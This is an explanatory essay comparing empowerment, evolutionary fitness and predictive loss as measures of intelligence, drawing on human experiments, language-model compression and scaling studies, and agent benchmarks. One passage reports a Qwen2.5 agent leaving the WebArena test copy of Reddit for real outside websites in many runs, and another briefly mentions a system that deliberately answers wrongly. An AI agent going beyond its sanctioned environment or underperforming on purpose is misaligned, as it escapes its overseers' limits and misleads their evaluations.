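| Average elements in the final collection | 51 | 89 | 28 |
| Effect of empowerment on choices | 0.38 | 0.30 | −0.05 |
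| Effect of uncertainty on choices | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The effect of empowerment vanished in Tiny Pixels, where players had no way to guess which elements would provide options. They may still have wanted options. People can act on empowerment only as far as they can predict the results of their actions, just as a robot can calculate it only from a model of the world.

The 0.38 effect probably overstates how much players sought empowerment. A combination that fails can't be empowering, so a player who cared only about success would also seem to seek empowerment. When the researchers compared successful choices only with other successful combinations, and failures with failures, the effect of empowerment was 0.08. It was 0.12 in another analysis that controlled for the predicted chance of success. These analyses used different versions of the empowerment score, so the numbers are only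 roughly comparable, but most of the original effect seems to reflect a preference for combinations that work. Players also tended strongly to reuse elements they had just used, with an effect of 1.76, partly because the game leaves elements from failed combinations in the work area.

It is also hard to tell whether players wanted options for their own sake. Someone who only wants a large collection has good reason to make productive elements first. The volunteers earned ten cents for each discovery, so empowerment was a way for them to make money. One finding by Brändle and colleagues seems to favour a motive beyond success. In the original game, people were more likely to keep playing if their latest elements were empowering, but less likely if their latest combinations had merely succeeded. Yet a player who has just made a human also has many easy discoveries ahead, so anyone who likes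 discoveries has a reason to continue. The researchers mention other explanations they have not tested, such as players setting themselves a goal like making a solar cell.

Players never use up elements or close off paths in the game, so it can't show what people do when keeping their options open conflicts with a goal, which is where empowerment's predictions are most distinctive. Like most of the experiments with robots, it tests a motive rather than an ability. The analysis covers which combinations people chose, not whether those who cared more about empowerment were cleverer or discovered more.

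### Later studies of children and adults

*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025) comes closer to testing ability. Adults, children and artificial agents explored an open-world video game, and the researchers scored them by what they achieved. People with higher empowerment scored higher, as did people with higher entropy, a measure of how varied their experience of the game was. Information gain, the amount a player learns from each observation, was less closely related to score, perhaps because a player can gain a lot of information by trying actions that turn out to do nothing.

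Entropy rose quickly at first and then levelled off, whereas empowerment rose steadily. People may seek variety first and control later. Empowerment and achievement were correlated, but either could cause the other. In games of this kind, an achievement such as making a tool usually lets a player do new things, so success would raise empowerment even in players who never sought it.

*Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025) separates empowerment from two simpler preferences that could be mistaken for it. A person might like control, even over something that has only one effect, or might like variety, even when it is random. Empowerment requires both control and variety. An on-off switch gives 1 bit of control over a lamp, and a dimmer with eight distinguishable levels gives 3 bits. A lamp that flickers at random between eight levels is just as varied but gives no control. The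 researchers showed children and adults unfamiliar machines that differed in controllability and variability, and found that both groups were sensitive to both properties. This is a cleaner test of the motive than the alchemy game, because someone who only wanted their actions to work would have no reason to prefer the dimmer to the switch.

### Comparisons between species

The fitness studies all compare members of one species, such as flies with other flies or large-brained guppies with small-brained ones. They can reveal a correlation or a trade-off within that species, but they give no common scale for ability across species, because avoiding a bitter jelly and finding the way through a maze are different tasks, done by animals with different bodies.

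Fitness doesn't provide a scale for comparing intelligence across species. Relative fitness compares types within a population. Growth rates can be compared across species, but they don't track intelligence. Some bacteria can double in number in 20 minutes, while a human population takes decades. Over the long run, any species that neither dies out nor grows without limit has an average growth rate close to zero, whether or not its members can solve problems.

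## Measurements on language models

Language models are easier to compare than species because researchers can give every model the same text to predict and the same tests to take. Researchers have long compared models by their loss. Measurements of empowerment are newer and cover far fewer models.

### Loss as compressed length

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss on each token is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that followed, and cross-entropy is the average of these losses. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its losses are 1, 2 and 3 bits, an average of 2 bits per token.

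The total of 6 bits is also the length of the text after compression. A method called arithmetic coding gives every possible text its own segment of the line from 0 to 1, with a length equal to the text's probability. The three tokens together have a probability of 1/64, so it takes about 6 binary digits to identify their segment. Anyone with the same model can turn the digits back into the text. A model that gave the same tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4 would need only about 4 digits. Rounding adds at most 2 bits to a whole file, so for a long text the file size and the total loss are practically equal.

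*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared compression with test scores for 31 publicly available models, such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The models compressed 131 million characters of web pages, 98 million of computer code and 101 million of mathematics papers, and took 12 standard tests of knowledge, coding and mathematics. Their average scores fell almost on a straight line when plotted against the bits used per character. The Pearson correlation was −0.93, where −1 would be a perfect downward line, and scores typically lay about 3 percentage points from the line. Within each of the three fields, the correlation was about −0.95.

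Anyone who decompresses the text also needs the model, so its size should count too. Huang and colleagues leave it out because it becomes negligible once there is enough text to compress, but their own texts are far too small for that. A model with 7 billion parameters, at the usual two bytes each, takes up about a hundred times as much space as all the web pages did. Their numbers are therefore held-out losses, not the sizes of complete compressed files.

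The correlation is striking because the models came from different companies and had different designs and training data. But larger models with more training tend to do better at both compression and tests, so the correlation can't show that better compression causes higher scores. The study also left out poorly trained models, whose scores are mostly noise. Huang and colleagues follow Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, which requires success in a wide range of environments, but 12 written tests don't cover such a range.

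The relationship between compression and benchmark scores may not always be linear. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) tested code models on a wider range of programming languages and tasks, and found a logarithmic curve. In the simplest such curve, each halving of the bits per character adds the same number of points to the score. Over a narrow range of losses, this curve is hard to tell from a straight line.

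### Loss as a forecast of ability

Engineers want loss to predict ability because they can predict loss itself. If a model has p parameters and trains on d tokens of text, its held-out loss roughly follows

$$L(p,d) = \epsilon + \frac{\zeta}{p^{\iota}} + \frac{\eta}{d^{\kappa}}$$

The Greek letters are constants that researchers fit to the results of smaller models. The first, ε, is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. If ability depended only on loss, a company could predict what a large model could do before paying to train it.

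Recent work supports this for models trained on the same data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) reported that such models have the same abilities when they have the same loss, whatever their size, architecture, training settings or tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens). *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on this result.

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared models of several sizes, trained using different methods of stretching a limited supply of text. All of them fell on a single curve of test performance against held-out loss. This is partly unsurprising, because on tests where small models score close to chance, the researchers replaced accuracy with the model's loss on the correct answer, so they were comparing one loss with another. But the single curve also held for average accuracy on five other tests.

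A language model's loss is a better guide to its general level of ability than to whether it can do a particular task. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) showed that loss predicts average performance over many tasks, but left individual tasks to later work. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, then examined that paper's 46 tasks separately. Performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them (39 per cent). On the other 28, it got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied erratically or showed no trend.

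### Tokenisers, test texts and memorised text

Losses per token aren't comparable between models with different tokenisers. Suppose a passage has 100 characters. One model splits it into 25 tokens with an average loss of 3.2 bits, and another splits it into 20 tokens with an average loss of 3.8 bits. The second model has a higher loss per token but a lower total loss, 76 bits rather than 80. Huang and colleagues therefore divide the total loss by the number of characters, and other researchers divide it by the number of bytes. Huang and colleagues also give every model the same amount of preceding text, up to 1,900 tokens, because models can usually predict better with more text.

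The ranking of models also depends on the text used to measure loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. When they measured loss on C4, the relation between loss and score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, was the same for both groups of models. When they measured loss on computer code instead, the models trained on C4 seemed to score much higher than RedPajama models with the same loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the same change of text reversed which collection looked better.

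Loss predicts performance on a task better when it is measured on text that resembles the task. In Huang and colleagues' study, the correlation between compression and scores on MMLU, a test that draws on exams and textbooks, was −0.89 for web pages and −0.93 for textbooks. The correlation was much weaker between mathematics tests and web pages, and between knowledge tests and code. Researchers therefore have to decide which abilities matter before they choose the text on which to measure loss.

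Memorising test text lowers a model's loss without improving its ability. Suppose a model needs 0.6 bits per character for new text and almost none for text it has memorised. If it has memorised a tenth of the test text, its average falls to 0.54 bits. To avoid this, Huang and colleagues used the newest texts they could get, from June to October 2023. Newer models may have trained on those texts, so a fair comparison today needs more recent ones.

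Memorisation can also raise test scores. Huang and colleagues checked for this by looking at the fifth of the tokens in each question to which a model gave the lowest probabilities. If even these probabilities were fairly high, the model had probably seen the question in training. The three Qwen models showed this pattern on two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MATH, and generally scored higher than their compression predicted. The researchers left these models out when calculating the correlation for mathematics.

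### Equal loss, unequal ability

Even with the same test text, two models with equal losses can differ in ability. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) varied weight decay, a setting that keeps shrinking a network's parameters during training, and then trained each model further on reasoning tasks. Models with lower losses usually did better afterwards. But in three of the five groups of models, some with similar losses scored differently, and in three groups some with lower losses did worse. These exceptions qualify the result of Mayilvahanan and colleagues, which implies that training settings such as weight decay should make no difference. The further training might explain some of the exceptions.

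*Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compared a network of 64 layers with one of 256 layers that were half as wide. The number of parameters in a layer grows roughly with the square of its width, so the two networks were about the same size. The 64-layer network had a significantly lower training loss but did slightly worse on tests. A comparison of held-out losses would be stronger evidence.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, give one reason for such mismatches. Loss is an average, and an average can improve while a model gets worse at its hardest cases. Suppose that every question has one correct response, and that two models give it these probabilities:

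| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct response | 1/4 for every question | 1/2 for nine questions in ten, 1/1,024 for the tenth |
| Average loss on correct responses | 2 bits | 1.9 bits |
| Questions solved in one attempt | 25% | 45% |
| Questions solved within 16 attempts | 99% | 90% |

Model B has the lower loss and does better with a single attempt, but it does worse with 16 attempts because it almost never answers the tenth question correctly.

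Chen and colleagues measure this weakness by the coverage profile, the share of responses in the data that a model makes at least N times too unlikely:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = P\!\left[\frac{\pi_D(y\mid x)}{\hat{\pi}(y\mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

Here $\pi_D$ is the probability of response y to prompt x in the data, and $\hat{\pi}$ is the model's probability. Lower values are better, and with N = 16 the value is zero for model A and 10 per cent for model B. Chen and colleagues prove that a low value is both necessary and sufficient for success when someone can pick the best of about N responses, provided that the data contain enough good responses. They also trained models to reason about graphs. The models' KL divergence from the data kept falling during training, but their coverage sometimes got worse, along with their success over many attempts.

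### Reinforcement learning

After a model has learned to predict text, developers often train it further with reinforcement learning. The model writes many answers, and training makes the rewarded ones, such as correct solutions to mathematics problems, more likely. This can raise test scores without lowering the loss on ordinary text, because the model no longer learns to imitate that text. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) found that a model trained this way wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, up from 0.3 before. Habits like this help a model with difficult problems but don't improve its predictions of newspaper text. Huang and colleagues tested only models without this further training because they considered the others no longer general-purpose compressors.

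Some of the gain from reinforcement learning comes from abilities that the model already had. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) gave models multiple attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. Models did better after reinforcement learning when they had few attempts, but the original models caught up and then solved more problems when they had tens or hundreds. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, making the original model begin its answer with the word "Alright" alone produced 35 per cent of the gain.

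*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) shows why a model's initial ability matters when it gets a reward only for complete success. A model that produced the desired behaviour about 3.5 per cent of the time before training made little progress for 40 steps, then learned it. A smaller model that started at about 0.5 per cent never learned it, because it almost never got a reward.

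Pre-training loss can predict how well a model will perform after reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human chess games, then on written examples of reasoning, and finally by reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Among models given the same amount of computing in the final stage, the loss on the games predicted final performance well. The amount of computing must be the same because a model can score very differently before and after reinforcement learning, even though its pre-training is the same.

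### Estimating empowerment from transcripts

Loss measures how well a model predicts text, whether or not it acts on anything. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, measured the effective empowerment of language models that play games, use websites and operate other software. Their score is the mutual information between the agent's current action and the state at a random later moment, given the current state. They average it over the states the agent visits, giving the near future more weight than the distant future.

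Web pages vary too much for anyone to count how often each action leads to each page. Song and colleagues therefore use a language network to turn every state and action into a list of numbers, and then train two contrastive estimators. Each has to pick the later state that really followed from a set of decoys. One estimator sees only the current state, and the other also sees the action. The score is the average difference between them:

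$$\mathbb{E}\left[\phi(s,a)\cdot\psi(s_+) - \phi(s)\cdot\psi(s_+)\right]$$

Here φ and ψ are trained networks, and each product is high when the later state $s_+$ is a likely match. Ideally, the difference is the logarithm of the factor by which the action multiplies that state's probability. If typing the right password raises the chance of later being on the administrator's page from 10 to 40 per cent, that page contributes 2 bits.

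The decoys come from other runs, so a single estimator would also count what the current state alone predicts. Subtracting the output of the estimator that isn't given the action is meant to remove this part.

But the subtraction creates its own bias, because each estimator gives a lower bound on mutual information, and the difference between two lower bounds can be above or below the true value. The two products also contain unknown constants, which may not cancel.

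### Tests in two games

Song and colleagues checked the estimator in two games small enough for direct calculation. In one, an agent moved around a five-by-five grid with four boxes. In the other, the Tower of Hanoi, it moved four disks between three rods without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The researchers calculated values for individual states directly by counting how often each action in each state led to each later state. These values correlated strongly with the estimator's.

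A strong correlation doesn't guarantee accurate values. In one comparison, the estimator averaged 0.149 bits on the grid, above the directly calculated 0.134, and 0.223 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, below the directly calculated 0.295.

Direct counting fails when many different sentences describe the same state, so the researchers also had a language model reword the observations. The estimator's typical error for a state was then 0.05 bits on the grid and 0.13 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, much smaller than the errors from direct counting. These small errors are hard to reconcile with another of their results, in which rewording lowered the average estimate for the Tower of Hanoi to 0.025 bits, 0.27 bits below the direct calculation.

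The researchers then varied the agents. When they removed the instruction to reason step by step before acting, the score fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. Giving the agents a memory of the three previous steps raised the score from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. Larger Qwen2.5 models had higher scores, but size made no clear difference among Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama models. Across these variations, agents with higher scores tended to earn more reward in the games.

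Song and colleagues also used the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm to calculate potential empowerment, the maximum an agent could have. As the researchers added boxes or disks, the agents' effective empowerment fell further below this maximum, and their rewards fell too. The growing gap is useful evidence because it reflects the agents' failure to use the control available to them.

### Websites and customer service

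The web tests used WebArena, a set of working copies of websites on which agents carry out tasks such as finding the price range of a printer. Four models worked on a code-hosting site, a copy of the forum Reddit, an online shop and the shop's administration pages. Song and colleagues compared the empowerment score with discounted reward, which gives less credit for a success that takes more steps. The two were correlated at 0.83 to 0.94 on three of the sites but showed no relationship on the online shop. Each of these results is based on only four models. When the researchers pooled all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was 0.39, which could easily be due to chance with so few points.

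Plain success rates agree less well with empowerment. For the three models from OpenAI, they were:

| Site | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code hosting | 11.1%, 0.42 bits | 14.4%, 0.51 bits | 12.2%, 0.38 bits |
| Reddit copy | 4.7%, 0.42 bits | 14.2%, 0.71 bits | 17.1%, 0.39 bits |
| Shop administration | 9.3%, 0.36 bits | 14.8%, 0.46 bits | 17.0%, 0.36 bits |
| Shop | 15.5%, 0.50 bits | 12.8%, 0.69 bits | 15.0%, 0.55 bits |

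On the Reddit copy, o3 succeeded more than three times as often as GPT-4o mini but had a slightly lower empowerment score. It took more steps than GPT-4o, which lowered its discounted reward. On the shop, the three models' order by empowerment score is the reverse of their order by success rate, although the differences in success are small enough to be due to chance. Song and colleagues suggest that the shop's tasks depend more on reasoning about prices than on getting to the right page.

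An agent can also have control that is useless for its task. The fourth model, a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters, left the Reddit copy for outside websites, often the real Reddit, in 43 of 106 runs. It did badly at the tasks, but the variety of pages it visited raised its empowerment score.

The results were similar in τ-bench, where agents handle customer-service requests by sending commands to other software. On airline requests, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters scored 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74 bits, the same order as their rewards. On retail requests, where the models passed only 3 to 7 per cent of the tasks, the order was reversed. The smaller models made up many different invalid commands and got many different error messages, so their actions carried a lot of information about what came next.

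Song and colleagues also tried five simpler measures, such as how varied an agent's actions were and how many different states it visited. None correlated with reward as strongly as empowerment did. In τ-bench, the share of states that were new to the agent came fairly close, with a correlation of 0.60 compared with 0.71 for empowerment, each calculated from six data points.

In another test, agents had to find a password and log in before they could use the shop's administration pages. GPT-4o with a one-step memory succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details had an average score of 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 bits for invalid ones. The score was therefore higher for the action that gave the agent more access, even though the agent got no reward for logging in.

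The negative value is an estimation error, because the true value for any action is a KL divergence, which can't be below zero. The estimate for invalid logins was therefore at least 0.094 bits too low, which is more than the difference between GPT-4o mini and o3 on any of the four sites. Retraining the estimator from a different random start could also change a model's score on a site by more than 0.1 bits.

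### Goals and random agents

Song and colleagues describe the score as goal-agnostic because it can be calculated without judging an agent's success. But the agents did have goals, which made their behaviour vary. Each game run had a random target, and the websites had their own tasks. Without these goals, a reliable agent might take the same action whenever it reached a given state, and it would then score zero, like the expert with one fixed goal.

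The choice of goals therefore affects the score. Suppose an agent at a crossroads is given one of four destinations and always reaches it. If all four are equally likely, its actions carry 2 bits of information about where it ends up. If one destination comes up 97 per cent of the time and the others 1 per cent each, they carry only 0.24 bits, although the agent is just as competent. If the researchers counted the destination as part of the state, the score would be zero in both cases, because the state would fully determine the action.

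The correlation with reward is also partly built in. If an agent successfully carries out different instructions, its actions will lead to different states. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved that success at many incompatible goals requires a minimum amount of information between actions and outcomes. A stricter test would calculate the score with one set of goals and compare it with success at unrelated ones. For the websites, Song and colleagues added goals written by a language model when they estimated empowerment and left them out of the reward, but these goals involved the same sites.

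Song and colleagues did not report a score for an agent that acts at random. Such an agent can outscore an expert over one step, but a longer horizon often removes its advantage. In a long corridor, an agent that steps left or right at random has 1 bit of effective empowerment over one step. Over ten steps, it has only about 0.08 bits, because the nine later moves obscure the effect of the first. An agent that walks steadily towards whichever end it is told to reach has 1 bit over both horizons.

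A longer horizon doesn't help where early choices are irreversible. If the corridor began with two doors that locked behind the agent, a random choice between them would permanently determine which side it was on, and would score 1 bit at any horizon. Random behaviour can also score well if each action has a distinct effect on what the agent sees next, as the invalid retail commands did.

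## Arguments for and against using each as a definition of intelligence

A measure can correlate with ability, as loss and effective empowerment do for some language models, and still be a poor definition of it. Children's height correlates with their age, for example, but doesn't define it. A definition of intelligence must also hold for agents whose ability doesn't match their circumstances or their record. Mahoney's compression test was in effect a proposal to define intelligence by loss. Most proposals that involve empowerment or evolution address other questions, such as what agents want or what makes something an agent.

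### Motives, agency and intelligence

Cannell (2022) argues in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* that a long-lived animal can't plan for reproductive success, which may lie 100 billion "clock cycles" of its neurons after birth, so it needs a nearer goal. He proposes empowerment, because agents with nearly any final goal would seek it. Knowledge, health, wealth and status help with almost anything an agent might want, and researchers call such aims convergent instrumental goals. Cannell adds that animals also need sexual attraction and attachment to family, since those that sought only empowerment would never mate.

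He also calls learning driven by empowerment the primary driver of human intelligence, but what drives intelligence is different from intelligence itself. Hunger drives people to learn to cook, for example, but it isn't a measure of how well they cook.

Another definition that AI theorists have discussed online is that an agent is intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve convergent instrumental goals. This avoids scoring every agent by one final goal. A machine that wants only paperclips shouldn't be judged by how many staples it makes, but a paperclip maker and a staple maker would both benefit from securing a supply of energy. Because the definition is about what an agent tends to achieve, an agent that fails through bad luck can still count as intelligent.

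One objection to this proposal was that it turns a theorem about repeated games into a definition. Gathering resources helps an agent only if it will get another turn in the same kind of world. An agent that answers a single mathematics problem has nothing to gather, yet its answer can be more or less intelligent. The defence was that games with many turns matter more, and that if intelligence were measured by accuracy on single questions, a system that deliberately answers wrongly would score as unintelligent. This is a fair criticism of accuracy, but the definition still doesn't cover single questions. It also depends on what the agent wants. An agent that wanted to die as soon as possible would gather nothing, even if it pursued that goal intelligently.

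In *Causal Entropic Forces* (2013), the physicists Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer proposed a link between intelligence and entropy. Their simulated systems always move in the direction that gives their possible future paths, up to some horizon, the most entropy. A particle that follows this rule goes to the middle of its box, and a cart keeps a pole upright. The behaviour resembles that of empowered agents, but the two quantities differ:

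$$H(\text{paths}) = I(\text{actions};\text{paths}) + H(\text{paths}\mid\text{actions})$$

Only the first term on the right measures control. Watching a roulette wheel with 37 pockets adds 5.2 bits of entropy per spin to a spectator's future but gives the spectator no control. The rule also leaves out much of what intelligence has to do, because the simulation program works out which direction has the most varied futures, which a real agent would have to find out for itself.

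An evolutionary theory can define intelligence separately from fitness. In *A Theory of Intelligences* (2023), the biologist Michael Hochberg treats intelligence as the ability to achieve goals through solving and planning, and also describes how traits that support it evolve. On this view, fitness helps explain why intelligence exists but doesn't measure it.

Other work uses similar quantities to define agency. *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (2026) uses empowerment for the part of its definition that explains why an agent acts. In *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026) define agency as the capacity to act on predictions. Intelligence, in their account, also requires an agent to learn from interaction, monitor how well it is learning, and change what it observes or does when learning falters. They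 conclude that current AI systems have agency but not intelligence. The distinction is useful because a thermostat can act on a good forecast without learning anything, though one may doubt that every intelligent system must monitor its own learning.

### Five test cases

The following cases separate intelligence from wealth, bodies, offspring and practice. "Empowerment" again means potential empowerment.

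| Case | Empowerment | Fitness | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A brilliant prisoner and a dull billionaire. The prisoner is more intelligent. | Wrong: the billionaire has more options. | Wrong: the number of children depends on circumstances and choice. | Right, if both predict the same unfamiliar material. |
| A skilled and an unskilled controller in identical bodies. The skilled one is more intelligent. | Wrong: both get the same score. | Right only where skill leads to more offspring. | Right, if the skill lies in forecasting. |
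| A thriving bacterium. It is not very intelligent. | Right: it has few actions and can distinguish few readings. | Wrong: it multiplies far faster than people do. | Depends on the test: it can't predict text, but its lineage may match the odds in its own surroundings almost perfectly. |
| A sterile but expert worker. Her expertise should count and her sterility should not. | Half right: neither makes any difference. | Wrong: she has no offspring. Inclusive fitness helps only if she aids relatives. | Right for the part of her expertise that consists of prediction. |
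| A system that has memorised its test. Its score should not count as intelligence. | Right, but only because nothing the system knows affects its score. | Wrong while conditions stay the same, since a fixed instinct then does as well as learning. | Wrong on the memorised test, right on a new one. |

The second case is the most damaging for empowerment, because only the controllers differ and empowerment doesn't distinguish them. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, accept this result. They treat empowerment as a property of the connection between a body and its environment, and state that it isn't meant to score a particular controller. Effective empowerment does distinguish the two controllers, but it can score one that chooses actions by coin flip above an expert.

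Loss does best in the table, partly because forecasting can reveal the abilities in question. It does worse where predicting well differs from acting well. A model that predicts beginners' chess moves with the lowest possible loss will play like a beginner if it makes the moves it expects. Its loss measures how well it matches the data, and the data may record poor decisions. A goalkeeper who knows where the ball will go may also be too slow to reach it, although that could be considered a physical limit rather than a lack of intelligence.

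### Repairs

**Averaging over environments.** Suppose a researcher could put the prisoner and the billionaire in each other's positions and average each person's scores. If the cell offers 3 bits of empowerment and the fortune 20, both people average 11.5 bits. Their scores are equal because averaging removes luck, which was the only thing that made empowerment differ between two people with the same body and senses.

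Averaging works much better for loss, because a predictor that does well on legal documents, birdsong and share prices probably has some general ability to find patterns. Averaging fitness across different conditions exposes instincts that suit only one set of conditions, but reproduction is still the only thing being measured.

A researcher could hold the body fixed by installing different controllers in one type of robot and comparing how they perform. This isolates the controller, but it makes empowerment equal for all of them. Fitness would then depend on the controller's decisions and how much energy it uses, so a very intelligent controller that used a lot of energy might rank below a simple one. The method also can't compare an octopus with a program, which a general definition of intelligence ought to allow.

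One could instead divide effective empowerment by potential empowerment to get the share of available control that a controller uses. With the faulty light switch, someone who chooses at random uses all 0.53 bits and gets 100 per cent, while someone who wants the lamp on and always chooses "up" gets zero.

**Counting only actions the agent could find.** Cannell points out that typing the right string of characters into a computer now would give you control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. Channel capacity counts such strings as if you knew them. A typical private key has 256 bits, so a random guess has about one chance in 10⁷⁷ of being right. Cannell suggests counting only the states that an agent could realistically reach, given limits on its computation.

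Counting only the action sequences an agent could discover brings empowerment closer to intelligence than any change of horizon or sensor does. A person who can work out how to open a safe would then have more empowerment than one who can't, even if their hands are equally capable. But to calculate this, a researcher would need to know which sequences each agent could discover, and that is most of what a measure of intelligence is supposed to show.

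**Looking inside the agent.** Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-centric learning*, propose "representational empowerment", which measures an agent's control over its own knowledge. They describe this knowledge as a library Z of reusable pieces. The agent imagines applying a sequence of editing operations ω, such as combining or generalising pieces, which produces a new library Z′. Representational empowerment is the largest possible mutual information between the operations and the result:

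$$\max\, I(Z';\omega\mid Z)$$

In the video game Minecraft, an agent that seeks control over its surroundings might build a fortress in a forest, which is useless if it later finds itself in a desert. An agent with high representational empowerment would know how to build and could adapt its designs to the materials at hand. In another example, an agent learning melodies merges separate programs for moving up and down the scale into one that takes the direction as an input. A single huge program that could generate any melody would have low representational empowerment, because small edits would change its output unpredictably.

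The prisoner could now outscore the billionaire, and two controllers in the same body could score differently. But irrelevant control would still count, since a library full of easily edited nonsense would also score highly. Zhou and colleagues limit this by having the agent consider a new program for its library only if it has proved useful in a task. That is sensible, but it makes the measure depend on tasks again, which empowerment was supposed to avoid.

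Takahashi and Hayashi measure bits per joule, separately for learning and for control. The learning ratio is the number of bits of structure in the environment that an agent newly stores, divided by the energy it consumes. The control ratio is the information that passes from actions to observations, divided by the expected energy, for the mix of actions that makes this ratio highest.

Their worked example compares two language models from the Pythia family, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. On one test, the larger model's loss is 2.98 bits per token and the smaller one's is 3.44. Over a billion tokens, the larger model therefore saves about 450 million bits. Training it took an estimated 4.4 billion more joules, which gives a saving of about 0.1 bits per additional joule. But this ratio is proportional to the length of the text. Over ten billion tokens, the same two models would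 give 1 bit per joule.

The choice of which energy use to count matters as much. Erasing a bit of memory at room temperature takes a minimum amount of energy, which sets a theoretical limit of about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule for a system that reuses its memory. An agent supplied with blank memory can in principle store any number of bits while releasing almost no heat, if researchers don't count the energy used to blank the memory. Takahashi and Hayashi therefore require researchers to report what they counted, and describe the result as an efficiency report, not a universal intelligence score.

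Efficiency also favours simple devices. A switch that provides 1 bit of control for a thousandth of a joule achieves 1,000 bits per joule. A human brain uses about 20 joules per second, so a person would need 20,000 bits of control per second to match the switch, even without counting the energy used by the rest of the body.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at new tasks, given its prior knowledge and experience. Suppose two students start with the same knowledge and both score 90 per cent on an exam, one after 10 hours of study and the other after 1,000. They have the same skill, but by Chollet's definition the first student is more intelligent.

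Chollet's definition accounts for the system that memorised its test, whose score shows only how much it had seen. It also suggests improving loss as a measure by comparing how many examples two systems need to reach the same held-out loss, instead of their final losses. But prior knowledge is hard to count. A newborn animal inherits the results of a long evolutionary history, while a language model starts with random parameters and reads more text than any person could. Which of them learns more efficiently depends partly on how much of the animal's inheritance counts as experience. Chollet's formal definition relies on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly either.

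### Loss and fitness as kinds of reward

Averaging over environments is already part of universal intelligence. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states Legg and Hutter's measure for any class of environments and any set of weights:

$$\Upsilon_w(\pi) = \sum_{\mu\in\mathcal{M}} w(\mu)\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Average loss fits this form. Let the agent's action at each step be a forecast $q_t$ of the next symbol, and let $x_t$ be the symbol that follows. The loss is $\ell_t = -\log_2 q_t(x_t)$. A forecast of zero for something that then happens would make the loss infinite, so the rules must forbid very small probabilities and thereby cap the loss at some $\ell_{\max}$. The environment then pays the reward

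$$r_t = \gamma_t\left(1 - \frac{\ell_t}{\ell_{\max}}\right)$$

where the weights $\gamma_t$ say how much each step counts and add up to 1. The total reward can never exceed 1, as Legg and Hutter require. If $L_\mu(\pi)$ is the agent's expected loss in environment μ, averaged with the same weights, then its expected total reward is $1 - L_\mu(\pi)/\ell_{\max}$, and

$$\Upsilon_w(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} w(\mu) - \frac{1}{\ell_{\max}}\sum_{\mu} w(\mu)\,L_\mu(\pi)$$

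The first sum is the same for every agent, so the agent with the lowest weighted average loss has the highest score. For example, if the maximum loss is 10 bits and two environments have weights of 3/4 and 1/4, an agent with losses of 2 and 6 bits has a weighted average loss of 3 bits and a score of 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. The usual test of a language model puts all the weight on one collection of text.

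In these environments, the forecast affects the reward but not what happens next. Low average loss therefore amounts to high universal intelligence for an agent that can only observe and predict. In most of Legg and Hutter's environments, the agent's actions also affect what happens next.

The same substitution works for fitness, with the logarithm of a lineage's growth factor as the reward. This reward must be rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. It also needs a minimum, because a lineage that dies out has a growth factor of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The agent is whatever determines how the lineage's members develop or behave.

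The plants in the earlier example leave 4 offspring if they match the weather and none if they don't. Suppose there are two equally weighted worlds, one where 70 per cent of years are wet and one where 30 per cent are.

| How the lineage divides its seeds | Growth in the wet world | Growth in the dry world | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 per cent for wet years | 1.119 bits | 0.630 bits | 0.874 bits |
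| half and half | 1.000 bits | 1.000 bits | 1.000 bits |
| in proportion to past years, after many years | close to 1.119 bits | close to 1.119 bits | close to 1.119 bits |

The lineage with a fixed 70/30 division does best at first in the world it suits but has the lowest average. A lineage that could adjust its division to the record of past years would end up with the highest average. Fitness averaged in this way rewards learning as well as a good fit to one place.

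The substitution also solves the problem of the bacterium. Legg and Hutter's agent is only a policy, and the body is part of the environment, so the policy gets no credit for the bacterium's rapid division. To compare the bacterium with a person, one would have each policy control the same set of bodies, and the bacterium's would control few of them well. The billionaire's money is also part of the environment. Fitness is still flawed as a definition because it rewards a single goal, so a policy that only does mathematics scores badly in every world.

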